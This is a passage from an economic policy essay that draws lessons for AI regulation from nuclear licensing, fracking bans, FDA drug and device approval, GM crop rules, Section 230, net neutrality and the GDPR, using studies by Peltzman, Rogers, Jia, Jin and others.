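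A week later the NRC set a target of about a year for most contested hearings and six months for the simplest. Contested hearings often used to take years, according to *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (Newsroom America, 2026). In November the agency narrowed its independent safety committee's work to new designs and significant safety issues (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). A much broader rewrite of reactor licensing, at 553 pages, was still a proposal in July (Patel, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026).

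These final rules change the procedure more than the safety standards, and it is too early for them to have affected what a plant costs to build. Shortening hearings held before construction saves little interest, because a company has spent little by then. Shorter hearings would help more by letting a company plan. The two-reactor expansion of the Vogtle plant in Georgia is a reason for caution. Its builders received permission to build and permission to operate together in 2012, but by 2020 its expected cost had still risen from $14 billion to $25 billion.

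### Fracking in New York and Pennsylvania

Shale gas allows a clearer comparison than nuclear power because New York and Pennsylvania, neighbouring states that both lie above the gas-bearing Marcellus Shale, made opposite choices about fracking. Fracking extracts gas by pumping water, sand and chemicals underground to crack the rock. New York stopped issuing permits in 2008 and announced a ban in 2014, while Pennsylvania let companies drill thousands of wells.

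*Labor market dynamics and the unconventional natural gas boom* (Timothy Komarek, 2016) uses difference-in-differences to compare the region's drilling counties with counties where New York's policy prevented drilling. In the first years of the boom, employment in the drilling counties rose by about 7% and earnings by about 11% relative to the others. Much of the work is temporary, since drilling a well takes far more people than running one. The gap may also overstate New York's loss if some companies drilled in Pennsylvania because they couldn't drill in New York.

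The effect on New York as a whole was small. If the counties with the best gas have around 200,000 jobs, 7% is 14,000 jobs, or about 0.15% of the state's total. The loss was much larger for landowners waiting to lease their farms. *Valuation of expectations* (Boslett, Guilfoos and Lang, 2016) estimated that the moratorium cut the value of the New York properties most likely to see drilling by about 23%. Buyers had apparently expected lease payments to outweigh noise, traffic and pollution.

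Those buyers may have underestimated the harm. *Hydraulic fracturing and infant health* (Currie, Greenstone and Meckel, 2017) studied 1.1 million births in Pennsylvania and found that babies whose mothers lived within a kilometre of a fracked well were about 25% more likely to have a low birth weight. It found no effect beyond three kilometres. *The Housing Market Impacts of Shale Gas Development* (Muehlenbachs, Spiller and Timmins, 2015) found that nearby drilling lowered the value of homes that relied on private wells for water, while homes with piped water gained slightly.

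*The Local Economic and Welfare Consequences of Hydraulic Fracturing* (Bartik, Currie, Greenstone and Knittel, 2019) estimated that allowing fracking in American shale regions was worth about $2,500 a year to the average local household, after subtracting the damage to local life. That suggests New York's ban left its gas counties worse off on balance. But the effect differs greatly between a landowner who collects royalties and a family who rents beside a well, and the estimate may leave out health risks that residents don't know about.

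### What carries over to AI

Nuclear power was hurt most by rules that changed in the middle of expensive projects, and the same could happen to AI. An accident at one AI company could bring new requirements for every data centre and model under construction. Requiring approval before sale would also cause delay at the worst time, after a developer has paid for training. At 8% annual interest, a three-month wait on a model that cost $490 million to train would add about $10 million, so most of the loss would come from missed sales.

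AI developers could otherwise absorb the cost of approval more easily than reactor builders did. Each reactor needed its own site, permit and workforce, while a developer can train a model once and sell it to millions of customers. Changing a model after release is also usually easier than rebuilding a cooling system, although a developer cannot recall a model once the public has been able to download it. But delays to AI could reduce output more, because a business waiting for an AI system may have no close substitute, whereas a utility that gave up on a reactor could burn coal.

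The AEC's history also bears on the design of an AI regulator. The agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power, which helped destroy public trust in it, and in 1974 Congress split it in two. The three AI bills now before Congress would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote American business.

Fracking is a closer analogy for data centres than for AI models. New York's ban covered drilling but not buying gas, so New Yorkers kept heating their homes with gas from Pennsylvania and elsewhere. Similarly, the state's pause on data centres doesn't stop residents from using AI that runs in Ohio, though a rule covering AI sold in the state might. But New York can still drill for its gas if it lifts the ban, while a data centre built in Ohio instead is unlikely to move to New York.

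## Medicines, medical devices and genetic engineering

Current US AI laws let developers release models without permission. The MONITOR Act would change that. The longest record of requiring permission is in medicine, where companies have had to clear new drugs with the FDA since 1938. Congress and the agency have tightened and loosened the requirements several times, so economists have had several chances to measure the economic costs of requiring approval before sale.

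### The drug law of 1962

Before 1962 a company had to show only that a drug was safe. If the FDA didn't object within a set period, normally 60 days and at most 180, the company could start selling it. Senator Estes Kefauver argued that this let companies charge high prices for new drugs that barely worked, but Congress acted only after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe.

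An FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law, but companies could hand out experimental drugs almost freely. According to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), about 1,200 American doctors received more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets, and ten women who took them early in pregnancy had deformed babies.

The 1962 amendments made companies prove that a drug worked, removed the time limit on FDA reviews and gave the agency control over human trials. A Cato Institute (2024) article quotes two drug researchers who doubt that these rules would have stopped thalidomide, because few laboratories used the strain of rodent that would have revealed the danger. Even if they are right, the amendments addressed how the drug had reached American women, which was through human trials.

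The paperwork for new drugs grew quickly. The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 73 pages for a new cough medicine in 1948 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968.

### Peltzman's estimate and its critics

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, produced the best-known estimate of what the law cost, in five steps:

1. Explain how many new drugs appeared each year from 1948 to 1962 by the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available.
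2. Use that relationship to predict how many would have appeared later without the law. The prediction was 41 a year, and companies introduced 16.
3. Estimate what new drugs were worth to buyers beyond the price they paid. Each year's new drugs were worth about $52 million a year before the law and $10 million after it.
4. Treat that $42 million gap as lasting forever. At a 10% discount rate, each year's missing drugs cost buyers $420 million.
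5. Subtract the money that buyers no longer wasted on drugs that didn't work.

The net loss was between $330 million and $400 million a year, which Peltzman compared to a 5 to 10% tax on prescriptions. That was a heavy burden on the prescription drug market but only about 0.04% of GDP at the time.

Critics attacked the last step, in which Peltzman assumed that doctors would stop prescribing a useless drug within four years. Sales of drugs introduced before 1962 held up over four years, so he concluded that the waste had been trivial. But doctors may not notice that a drug is useless, since many patients recover anyway.

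The FDA later had outside scientists review the drugs it had approved for safety alone. By 1984 the agency had found about 2,225 of some 3,400 products effective for at least one use, and about a third had not passed, according to FDA Law Blog's *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*. Peltzman's own check, based on the American Medical Association's evaluations, was more favorable. He classed 16 of 80 drugs from 1960 to 1962 as doubtful or no better than a cheaper alternative, and 9 of 94 later ones.

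Part of the difference is probably that Peltzman's estimate covers only new chemicals. Before the law, companies also launched about 300 other products a year, mostly combinations of existing drugs, and the association's experts were especially critical of combinations. These launches fell to 94 a year, and Peltzman assumed that this drop neither helped nor hurt anyone. The estimate therefore leaves out the part of the market where the law may have done the most good.

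The number of new drugs had also already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before Congress passed the law. Peltzman replied that his model explained this decline by changes in demand and predicted a recovery. But he fitted the model to only 15 years of data and attributed the whole shortfall after 1962 to the law. Thalidomide would have made companies and doctors more cautious whatever the law, and chemists may already have made the easiest discoveries.

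Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), tried to separate these causes by comparing the US with Britain. British companies worked with the same science, and thalidomide had harmed British children, but until 1971 Britain didn't require proof that drugs worked. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the US and threefold in Britain. If the US figure had also fallen only threefold, it would have been about twice as high in 1966–70.

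Their full analysis found that the law had raised the average cost of a new drug by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, which was more than a third of the total increase. They had British figures for only two years before the law, so the baseline is uncertain. American rules also raised costs for British companies that sold in the US, which would make the estimate too low. Peltzman was probably right that the law greatly reduced innovation, but wrong to blame it for the entire fall.

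The law also changed who developed drugs and where they sold them first. Grabowski and Vernon found in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* that innovation became more concentrated in large multinational companies. American companies also launched a growing share of their discoveries in Britain before the United States.

Some of the delay came from how officials applied the law. The FDA approved no new heart or circulation drugs between 1968 and 1972, and Seidman's sources blamed one official who distrusted the industry and had the power to block approvals. The agency's managers removed the bottleneck without any change in the law.

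At a 1973 hearing, senators challenged Peltzman to name a valuable drug that Britain had and America lacked. He mentioned two heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol. By 1975 doctors had linked practolol to severe eye damage, and its maker withdrew it from general use. Oxprenolol proved much safer.

### Faster reviews after 1992

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers with the money. In return, the agency had to decide on 90% of applications by a deadline. Average approval times fell from 24.2 months to 14.2 between 1991 and 2002. In *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts (PDUFA)*, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues credit the law with about two-thirds of that drop, or six to seven months.

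Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimate that earlier access to drugs through faster reviews was worth 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons led to the loss of at most 56,000. The gain is an economic value converted into years of life, not a count of the extra years patients lived. Even so, the estimated benefit would have to be more than three times too high for the faster reviews to have done net harm.

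Other studies looked for signs that faster approval made drugs less safe. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) found that 26.7% of drugs approved after the 1992 law later received the FDA's strongest warning or left the market, compared with 21.2% of those approved before it. Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, counted only the warnings and found no significant change.

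Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard scholar of drug regulation, and two colleagues found that the FDA approved many drugs just before its deadlines. Companies were more than five times as likely to withdraw these drugs as other drugs for safety reasons, according to HealthDay's *Drugs Approved Under Deadline More Likely to Run Into Trouble Later*. Rushed reviews could explain this, but so could weak evidence for the drugs, because officials would naturally take longest over doubtful cases. Carpenter suggested relying less on deadlines and more on steady growth in the FDA's resources (Harvard News Office, 2008).

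Casey Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* concludes that the accelerated approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits, partly because it changed the course of the whole economy. The FDA still required large trials, and much of the time saved came from governments paying for production before the results were in. A regulator can therefore speed up approval while still requiring evidence from large trials.

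### How long trials steer research

Even a fast regulator can't shorten a trial that has to run long enough for researchers to measure whether patients survive. A company usually files its patent before trials begin, so every extra year of testing leaves it one less year of patent-protected sales.

In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015), Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams studied how the length of clinical trials affects cancer research. They compare two prostate cancer trials. One, for advanced disease, followed patients for about a year and took three years in all. The other, for early-stage disease, followed them for about nine years and took 18. A company that filed a 20-year patent at the start of each trial would have 17 years left to sell the first treatment and two to sell the second.

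Companies invested less in research on cancers whose patients lived longer. A ten-percentage-point increase in the five-year survival rate was associated with about 9% less research. The pattern was weaker in publicly funded trials, which suggests that commercial incentives caused much of it. Companies also did more research on blood cancers, where the FDA accepts earlier measures, such as changes in blood counts, in place of survival. Budish, Roin and Williams estimate that American patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the bias against long trials. That total depends on strong assumptions about how research spending extends lives, but the bias itself is well supported.

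Peltzman's method would not detect this kind of loss, because the number of new drugs could stay the same while companies worked on the wrong ones. Shorter patents or impatient investors would also increase the loss, so approval is only part of the cause.

### Medical devices after the FDA relaxed its rules

American law sorts medical devices into three classes. Class III devices, the riskiest, generally need full approval based on clinical evidence. Class II devices usually need only be substantially equivalent to a product already on sale. Makers of Class I devices usually only have to register with the FDA.

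Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the FDA moved whole types of device to a less strictly regulated class, such as soft contact lenses from class III to class II. Rogers used a difference-in-differences design to compare these devices with three groups: similar devices that the FDA never moved, devices for the same ailments, and devices that the FDA moved years later. Before each change, patents and market entry followed similar trends for the moved devices and the comparison groups, and companies found it hard to predict when a change would come.

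| | Class III to II (12 device types) | Class II to I (56 device types) |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of the old process | $75 million | $24 million and a ten-month delay |
| Patents | Up by at least 140% | Up 62%, but not statistically significant in the preferred comparison |
| New firms | Up 600% | Up 72% |
| Prices of procedures using the device | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Serious injuries | No consistent change | Hospitalisations down 61 to 71% |

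The 600% increase looks less dramatic in absolute terms, because new firms went from entering each device type about once a decade to about seven times a decade. The cost figures come from a survey of mostly young companies, whose costs may have been unusually high. The 32% fall in prices is based on only 15 device types that a language model matched to medical procedures. When Rogers used matches made by human experts, the fall was about 13%.

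Lighter rules helped newcomers most. After devices moved from Class III to Class II, the companies with the least experience of FDA reviews submitted about 850% more devices, and the most experienced submitted about 50% more. This strongly supports the argument that approval protects established firms. Research by Ariel Stern of Harvard Business School also supports it. The first company to make a new kind of device loses about 7% of its expected lifetime revenue because its review takes longer, and small companies are less likely to go first, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*.

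Surprisingly, devices became safer when the FDA stopped reviewing them. Rogers attributes this to legal liability. In the 1990s, FDA clearance gave many Class II manufacturers a defence if an injured patient sued. When their devices moved to Class I, the manufacturers lost that defence and so had more reason to make the devices safe.

Two tests support this explanation. Large companies, which have more to lose in court, filed more safety patents and had larger declines in injuries than small ones, some of which could escape damages by going bankrupt. When the FDA relaxed rules in 2015 for devices that had no such legal protection, safety didn't improve.

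The safety results are less certain than those on innovation. Fiedler's *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, on an earlier version, describes the results for devices leaving Class III as mixed in sign and somewhat noisy. The latest version still suggests a possible rise in hospitalisations. The FDA also chose the less dangerous devices in each class, so the results don't show what would happen if it relaxed the rules for every device.

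The age of the technology mattered too. Rogers estimates that moving a device type to a more lightly regulated class stops making injuries worse once the type has existed for about 30 years if it was in Class III, or 63 years if it was in Class II. Before then, engineers are still finding out how it fails.

Rogers estimates that the extra innovation is worth roughly $53 million a year for each device type. At that rate, relaxing the rules for 100 types would be worth about $5 billion a year, or 0.02% of US GDP.

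### Asilomar and the Cambridge ordinance

Early in the development of genetic engineering, in July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers worldwide to voluntarily stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments.

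The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, turned this into guidelines in 1976 that bound only researchers who took federal money. The NIH began relaxing them in 1978, as evidence grew that the work was safer than people had feared, and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. So governments can loosen rules on a new technology within a few years, which contradicts one premise of the case against early regulation.

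The guidelines still hindered some research. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make insulin with a human gene had to work at a British military laboratory in Porton Down, because it had no access to a secure enough American laboratory. The attempt failed when rat DNA contaminated the samples. Genentech, a young Californian company, built its gene from chemicals, which the guidelines didn't cover, and made human insulin first. Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah associate this kind of workaround with narrow rules.

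Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further than the NIH. When Harvard planned a high-containment laboratory in 1976, Mayor Alfred Vellucci objected and the city council halted the riskier experiments. A panel of residents, most with no scientific training, spent months questioning experts. In February 1977 the council adopted the panel's recommendations, which extended the federal guidelines to everyone in the city, including private companies.

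Cambridge later became one of the world's two leading centres of biotechnology. In 1981 the council set permit rules for commercial laboratories, and the biotechnology company Biogen opened one there the next year. Maryann Feldman and Nichola Lowe argued in a 2008 study that the ordinance helped, because companies knew what the city required and residents had already been able to give their views.

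Cambridge's biotechnology industry may owe its growth to Harvard and MIT rather than to the city's ordinance. Princeton and Amherst passed similar ordinances and never became comparable centres, while Genentech grew in South San Francisco without one, so settled local rules were neither necessary nor sufficient. But companies could have avoided the Cambridge rules by moving a few miles, and many chose to come anyway. This is good evidence that a moderate local rule need not drive an industry away.

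### Genetically modified crops in Europe and America

The United States decided in 1986 to regulate genetically modified crops under its existing laws on food, pesticides and plant pests. The European Union passed a separate law in 1990 that required approval for any crop made by genetic engineering. The EU approved no new crops from 1998 to 2004, after several governments said they would block approvals, although no law had suspended the process. A World Trade Organization panel ruled in 2006 that this had caused undue delay.

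European field trials of genetically modified organisms fell by 76% between 1998 and 2001, according to the European Commission. Its Joint Research Centre found that 61% of the companies it surveyed had cancelled research projects on modified organisms in the previous four years. In the US, regulators authorised a record 1,194 field releases in 2002 and about 800 a year afterwards.

Some of the research moved to America. BASF, a German chemical company, waited more than a decade for permission to grow a starch potato, which the EU gave in 2010. Two years later the company stopped selling the potato in Europe and moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina.

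More than 90% of American maize, soya and cotton is now genetically modified, while European farmers are allowed to grow only one modified maize, which is planted mostly in Spain. Regulation was not the only cause of this difference. Large European supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their own products in the late 1990s because customers objected, and the governments that blocked approvals were responding to the same opposition. Many companies would have cut their European research even under American rules.

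Europe lost little growth by restricting genetically modified crops. A 2014 review of 147 studies by Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim found that these crops raised yields by 22% on average, with larger gains in developing countries. Farming makes up less than 2% of the EU's GDP, so even a 5% rise in all its farm output would have added less than 0.1% to GDP. European livestock farmers also import millions of tonnes of modified soya a year, so Europe gets some of the benefit of crops its farmers can't grow.

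### Whether approval creates demand

Supporters of regulatory approval argue that it can enlarge a market by reassuring buyers who can't judge quality. Suppose half the drugs on sale are worth $100 to a patient and half are worthless. Patients who can't tell them apart will pay at most $50. If a working drug costs $60 to develop and make, nobody will sell it. If the regulator keeps out the worthless drugs and approval adds $20 to the cost, the maker can charge up to $100 and earn up to $20.

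Carpenter and two colleagues developed this argument in 2010, but Peltzman had already considered it. He noted that private testers can't charge everyone who uses their verdicts, and that buyers distrust verdicts manufacturers pay for. If approval had solved this problem, companies would have launched more drugs after 1962, but they launched fewer. The average new drug had 3.9% of prescriptions in its category a year after launch, down from 8.3% before 1962. It cost 21% more than older drugs, down from 41%.

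These figures are strong evidence that requiring proof of effectiveness didn't enlarge the market in the 1960s. They aren't conclusive, because thalidomide may have made doctors wary of all new drugs, and the FDA was already checking safety before 1962. There is no modern comparison between having drug approval and not having it.

The evidence from medical devices also doesn't support the argument that regulation sustains buyers' confidence. When the FDA stopped reviewing low-risk devices, new firms entered the market, which would have been unlikely if buyers were losing confidence. Hospitals buy many of these devices and can judge them better than patients can judge drugs.

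Official approval did little to create demand for genetically modified food in Europe. British ministers had insisted that beef was safe until 1996, when they admitted a probable link between mad cow disease and deaths in people, so consumers had little reason to believe later assurances. In the United States, the FDA approved the country's first genetically modified salmon in 2015 after about two decades, but large retailers refused to stock it, and its producer stopped farming fish in 2024. Approval can create demand only if buyers trust the regulator and their main worry is quality.

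Most businesses can cheaply try an AI model on their own work before they commit to it, so they have less need for a regulator to judge its everyday quality than patients do with medicines. They would find it much harder to test for rare failures, such as a model leaking data under attack, and regulatory approval might reassure them about those.

### Rules that stop short of approval

The largest losses in these cases came from waiting and from the cost of producing the required evidence before earning any revenue. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose neither, so Peltzman's estimate is almost no guide to what they will cost. It is much more relevant to the MONITOR Act, although a regulator that asked only for evidence of safety would be more like the FDA before 1962 than the FDA since.

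AI laws that rely on disclosure, accident reports and liability look more like the rules for Class I devices. Rogers's results are encouraging for such laws because safety improved under the Class I rules, but only where the technology was old and the manufacturer could afford to pay damages. Frontier AI is new, and a serious enough accident could cost more than any developer could pay. Rogers suggests requiring small device makers to carry insurance, so that insurers have a reason to check that the devices are safe. This could also work for small AI companies, but no insurer could cover a catastrophe.

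A rule that doesn't require approval can also become an approval requirement in practice, without a vote to change it. Europe's approval requirement for genetically engineered crops similarly became, in effect, a ban on new ones when governments stopped approving them. Two of the three AI bills in Congress don't require approval, but the regulator could block a model, so a developer might delay a release until officials signal that they won't object.

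The FDA also used injury records to decide which devices to move to Class I, and without them it would have had little basis for relaxing its rules. An AI law that requires incident reports would collect the same kind of evidence, which could later justify looser rules as well as stricter ones.

Regulators also find it hard to catch up with products already on sale. The review of drugs approved before 1962 began in 1966. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a final decision from May 2026 and five cases that are still open, and companies may keep selling the drugs in those cases until they are decided. Most AI models will be obsolete long before such a slow review could finish, but a model that the public can download may stay in use for as long as people want it.

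## The internet: light rules in the United States, privacy law in Europe

People who cite nuclear power and drug approval as warnings usually cite the American internet as the example to follow. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has argued for years that American policymakers chose light rules for the internet in the 1990s, that the world's largest technology companies grew under them, and that AI should get the same treatment. Researchers have measured the economic effects of the GDPR, Europe's best-known digital law, more thoroughly than those of any other rule on digital business.

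### The American rules of the 1990s

In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for an anonymous user's post accusing a brokerage firm of fraud. The court reasoned that Prodigy was a publisher because it removed offensive posts from its message boards, so a service that removed nothing would have been safer. Congress reversed the result in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Under that law, a website is not the publisher of what its users write, and it can delete posts without losing that protection.

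The protection matters because websites carry so many posts. If a site's users write 100 million posts a day and one post in a million leads to a lawsuit that costs $50,000 to defend, the site pays $5 million a day, or about $1.8 billion a year, even if it wins every case.

In July 1997 the Clinton administration published its Framework for Global Electronic Commerce. The administration wanted private companies to lead, and governments to provide only a "predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple legal environment". It preferred to let companies regulate themselves on privacy, whereas the EU had adopted a data protection directive in 1995. The framework was a policy statement and bound nobody.

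In 1998 Congress barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access or taxes that singled out online commerce. Online shops gained more from a 1992 Supreme Court ruling that a state couldn't make a seller collect sales tax unless the seller had a physical presence there. The economist Austan Goolsbee estimated in 2000 that applying ordinary sales taxes online would reduce the number of online buyers by up to 24%. When states later made Amazon collect the tax, households there cut their Amazon purchases by 9.4%, according to Baugh, Ben-David and Park, who also found some evidence that people bought from competing retailers instead. So the tax advantage partly moved sales from other shops to online ones, which adds much less to GDP than new sales would.

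### America's other advantages

An American startup in 1997 could sell to about 270 million people in one language and one currency. It could also raise money more easily than a European one. Venture capital has averaged 0.7% of GDP a year in the US over the past decade and 0.2% in the EU, according to *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a research summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. The federal government had paid for the network that became the internet, and it supported the Stanford research that led to Google. Amazon, eBay and Yahoo started before Section 230.

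Strict regulation of telephone companies helped too. From 1983 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) exempted online services from the per-minute charges that long-distance carriers paid to local phone companies. Many Americans could therefore stay online for hours at the price of a local call, while phone companies in much of Europe charged by the minute.

Section 230 also can't easily explain why the winning companies were American, because it works like a sales-based rule. It protects anyone sued in an American court, including a Swedish or Chinese site with American users. The EU shielded websites too. Under its e-commerce directive of 2000, a host isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, provided it acts quickly once it finds out. This protection is weaker than Section 230's, but the legal gap is much narrower than the gap between the two industries.

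Researchers have no good comparison group for the rules of the 1990s, since each applied to the whole country at once. A small test came in 2018, when Congress removed part of Section 230's protection for sites that promote or facilitate prostitution. Within days of the vote, Craigslist closed its entire personal ads section, including ads unrelated to prostitution. Three years later, GAO reported that prosecutors had used the law's new criminal provision only once. This suggests that the threat of liability can lead sites to drop lawful services even when the government rarely enforces the law, which supports the claim that the original protection mattered. But the closure of one section of one website is little evidence of how that protection affected growth.

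### A copyright ruling and cloud investment

Cablevision, a New York cable company, wanted to let customers record programmes on its own computers instead of on a box at home. Film studios and television networks sued it for copyright infringement. In August 2008 a federal appeals court sided with Cablevision, mainly because the customer, not the company, made the copy. Companies that stored files for customers online faced a similar legal question, so the ruling lowered their legal risk in the United States but not in Europe.

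Josh Lerner of Harvard Business School compared venture investment in American and European cloud-computing companies before and after the ruling. He estimated that the ruling brought the American companies an extra $728 million to $1.3 billion over two and a half years. CCIA, the trade group behind the $600 billion estimate for federal preemption, funded the study.

That is $290 million to $520 million a year, or 1 to 2% of American venture investment at the time. Some of it may have been diverted from other American startups. The financial crisis also became acute a month after the ruling and may have affected American and European investors differently. Amazon had started renting out computing power in 2006, and the head start this gave American cloud companies could explain part of the difference attributed to the ruling.

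Lerner's result is still some of the best evidence that lighter liability attracts investment. But the court both reduced the companies' liability and settled an open question, so the study can't show whether investors were responding to a lighter rule or a clearer one. The closest parallel to the case in AI is the litigation over training models on copyrighted work, and safety rules resemble it much less.

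### Broadband investment and net neutrality

Net neutrality rules require internet providers to treat all traffic alike, so a provider can't slow down a video service that competes with its own. The FCC adopted such rules in 2010, lost most of them in court in 2014, adopted stricter ones in 2015, repealed those in 2017 and restored them in 2024. A federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025. Studies disagree about how the rules affected investment, even though so many reversals should make the effect easy to measure. The results tend to match the interests of the people who published them.

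Hal Singer, an economist who had done work for internet providers, found that capital spending by 12 large providers fell by 5.6%, or $3.6 billion, between 2014 and 2016. Free Press, an advocacy group that supports the rules, found that all publicly traded providers together spent about 5% more in the two years after the 2015 vote than in the two years before. Neither comparison separates the effect of the rules from other causes. AT&T, for example, had already told investors that its spending would fall once it finished a large network upgrade.

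George Ford of the Phoenix Center, a think tank critical of the rules, compared telecommunications with other industries and estimated that the threat of stricter regulation had cut investment by 20 to 30% between 2011 and 2015. His estimate depends heavily on whether the industries he chose would have followed the same path as telecommunications without that threat, and few industries would. Christopher Hooton, then chief economist of the Internet Association, whose members included Google and Facebook, found no effect from either the 2010 or the 2015 rules.

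Evidence from other countries supports the critics. Briglauer and three colleagues compared 32 OECD countries and estimated that net neutrality rules reduced investment in fibre networks by 22 to 25%. But most EU members came under the same rules at the same time, so the study has fewer than 32 independent cases.

The American repeal hasn't settled whether the rules reduced investment. Providers invested about $80 billion in 2018, more than the year before, and about $78 billion in 2019, according to their trade group, USTelecom. But the tax law of December 2017 also let companies deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately, which alone may explain the rise. Singer's $3.6 billion, if correct, was about 0.02% of GDP.

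### Why the GDPR is hard to measure

The GDPR covers anyone who handles the personal data of people in the EU, wherever they are based. A firm needs a legal basis, such as the customer's consent, for each use of data. It must collect no more data than it needs and report a data breach to the regulator within 72 hours. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The EU adopted the law in April 2016 and began to enforce it on 25 May 2018.

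Johnson (2024), in *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation*, reviews the studies of the GDPR and explains why their results should be interpreted with care. The law took effect in 31 countries on the same day in May 2018, so any other shock to Europe after that date can look like an effect of the law. It also changed how firms behaved elsewhere, which makes them a flawed comparison group. And many firms didn't comply. Regulators didn't fine the online advertising industry until the end of 2020. By September 2022 they had issued 1,279 public fines worth €2 billion, most of them for €10,000 or less. The studies therefore measure the effects of a law that firms only partly obeyed, and strict enforcement might have cost more and protected people better.

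### Venture capital

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, used difference-in-differences to compare startups in the EU and the US from July 2017 to September 2018. After GDPR took effect in May 2018, European startups made 17.6% fewer deals a week than the US trend implied, and the average deal raised 39.6% less. From this they roughly estimated that young European startups had lost between 3,604 and 29,819 jobs. The Common Sense Institute used the 39.6% figure in its Colorado estimate, although that figure covers only the first four months of enforcement.

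The version published in 2021 covers January 2014 to April 2019 and reports a 26.1% fall in monthly deals. *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, reports falls of 31% for startups that rely heavily on data and 34% for early-stage deals. The decline was largest in the first six months, and only part of it lasted through the next six.

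Critics of European regulation often apply a figure of this size more broadly. *GDPR Reduced EU VC Investment in Technology 26 Percent* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, reports a 26% fall in venture investment since the law. The 26.1% in the published study is a fall in the number of deals, not the amount invested, and the study's data end 11 months after enforcement began. ITIF also cites a $1.21 trillion gap between American and European venture funding from 2015 to 2024, but that period starts three years before the law applied.

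European deals may have fallen relative to American ones partly because investors moved deals from Europe to the US. Comparing the two regions counts each moved deal twice, once as a European loss and once as an American gain. Jia, Jin and Wagman got similar results when they compared Europe with the rest of the world excluding the US, so money moving to America is unlikely to explain most of the fall.

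Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, examined 97,717 deals from 2014 to 2019 to see which investors had pulled back. After enforcement began, American investors led 20.6% fewer European deals each month and put 13% less money into them. Deals led by European investors fell by about 13%, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out no change. European deals also became about 37% more likely to include both American and European investors, mostly because Americans joined deals that Europeans led.

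The total loss was small. Investment in deals with an American participant fell by about 10%, or $5.5 million a month in the average country. Across 24 countries, that is $1.58 billion a year, roughly 4% of the EU's venture capital and 0.01% of its GDP. According to NBER's summary, the American pullback eased over time. The Data Catalyst Institute, a policy group, supported two of the researchers.

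In a rewritten version of the paper, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) use a stricter test called a triple difference, which compares industries that rely heavily on data with other industries in both Europe and the US. If, for example, funding rounds fell by 30% in Europe's data-heavy industries and by 12% in its other industries, but stayed level in both groups in the US, the estimated effect of the law would be a drop of about 18 percentage points. A recession that hit all European startups equally would not affect the estimate.

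On this test, rounds with American but no European investors fell by 19.2% in the exposed European industries. This is the most convincing venture result, but the fall is only relative, so some American money may have moved to other European startups.

### Apps that disappeared and apps that never appeared

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps normally disappeared each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when GDPR enforcement began. About a third of all apps left the store over the surrounding year, and the number of new apps then fell by 47.2%.

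The researchers had no unaffected group to compare these apps with. In the year after enforcement began, 42.1% of apps made in the EU disappeared, as did between 37.7% and 50% of apps made in each of Israel, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and Taiwan. The law could have caused all these losses, because it binds any developer with European users, and apps that left the German store also left stores outside the EU. But the cause could also have been something unrelated to the law.

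Two findings suggest that the privacy law led to the removal of apps. Of apps that asked for sensitive information, such as a user's location, 29.7% disappeared within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of other apps. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in 11 said they had decided not to launch one.

The evidence on new apps is less clear, because launches had been falling since mid-2017 on both Google's and Apple's stores. Janßen and colleagues think developers were preparing for the law. But in 2017 Google also removed more than 700,000 apps for breaking its policies, and Apple began rejecting many apps built from templates. Janßen and colleagues reply that Google's measures came too early or too late to explain the sudden exit of apps in 2018. Their reply is convincing for the exits but less so for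 the gradual fall in launches.

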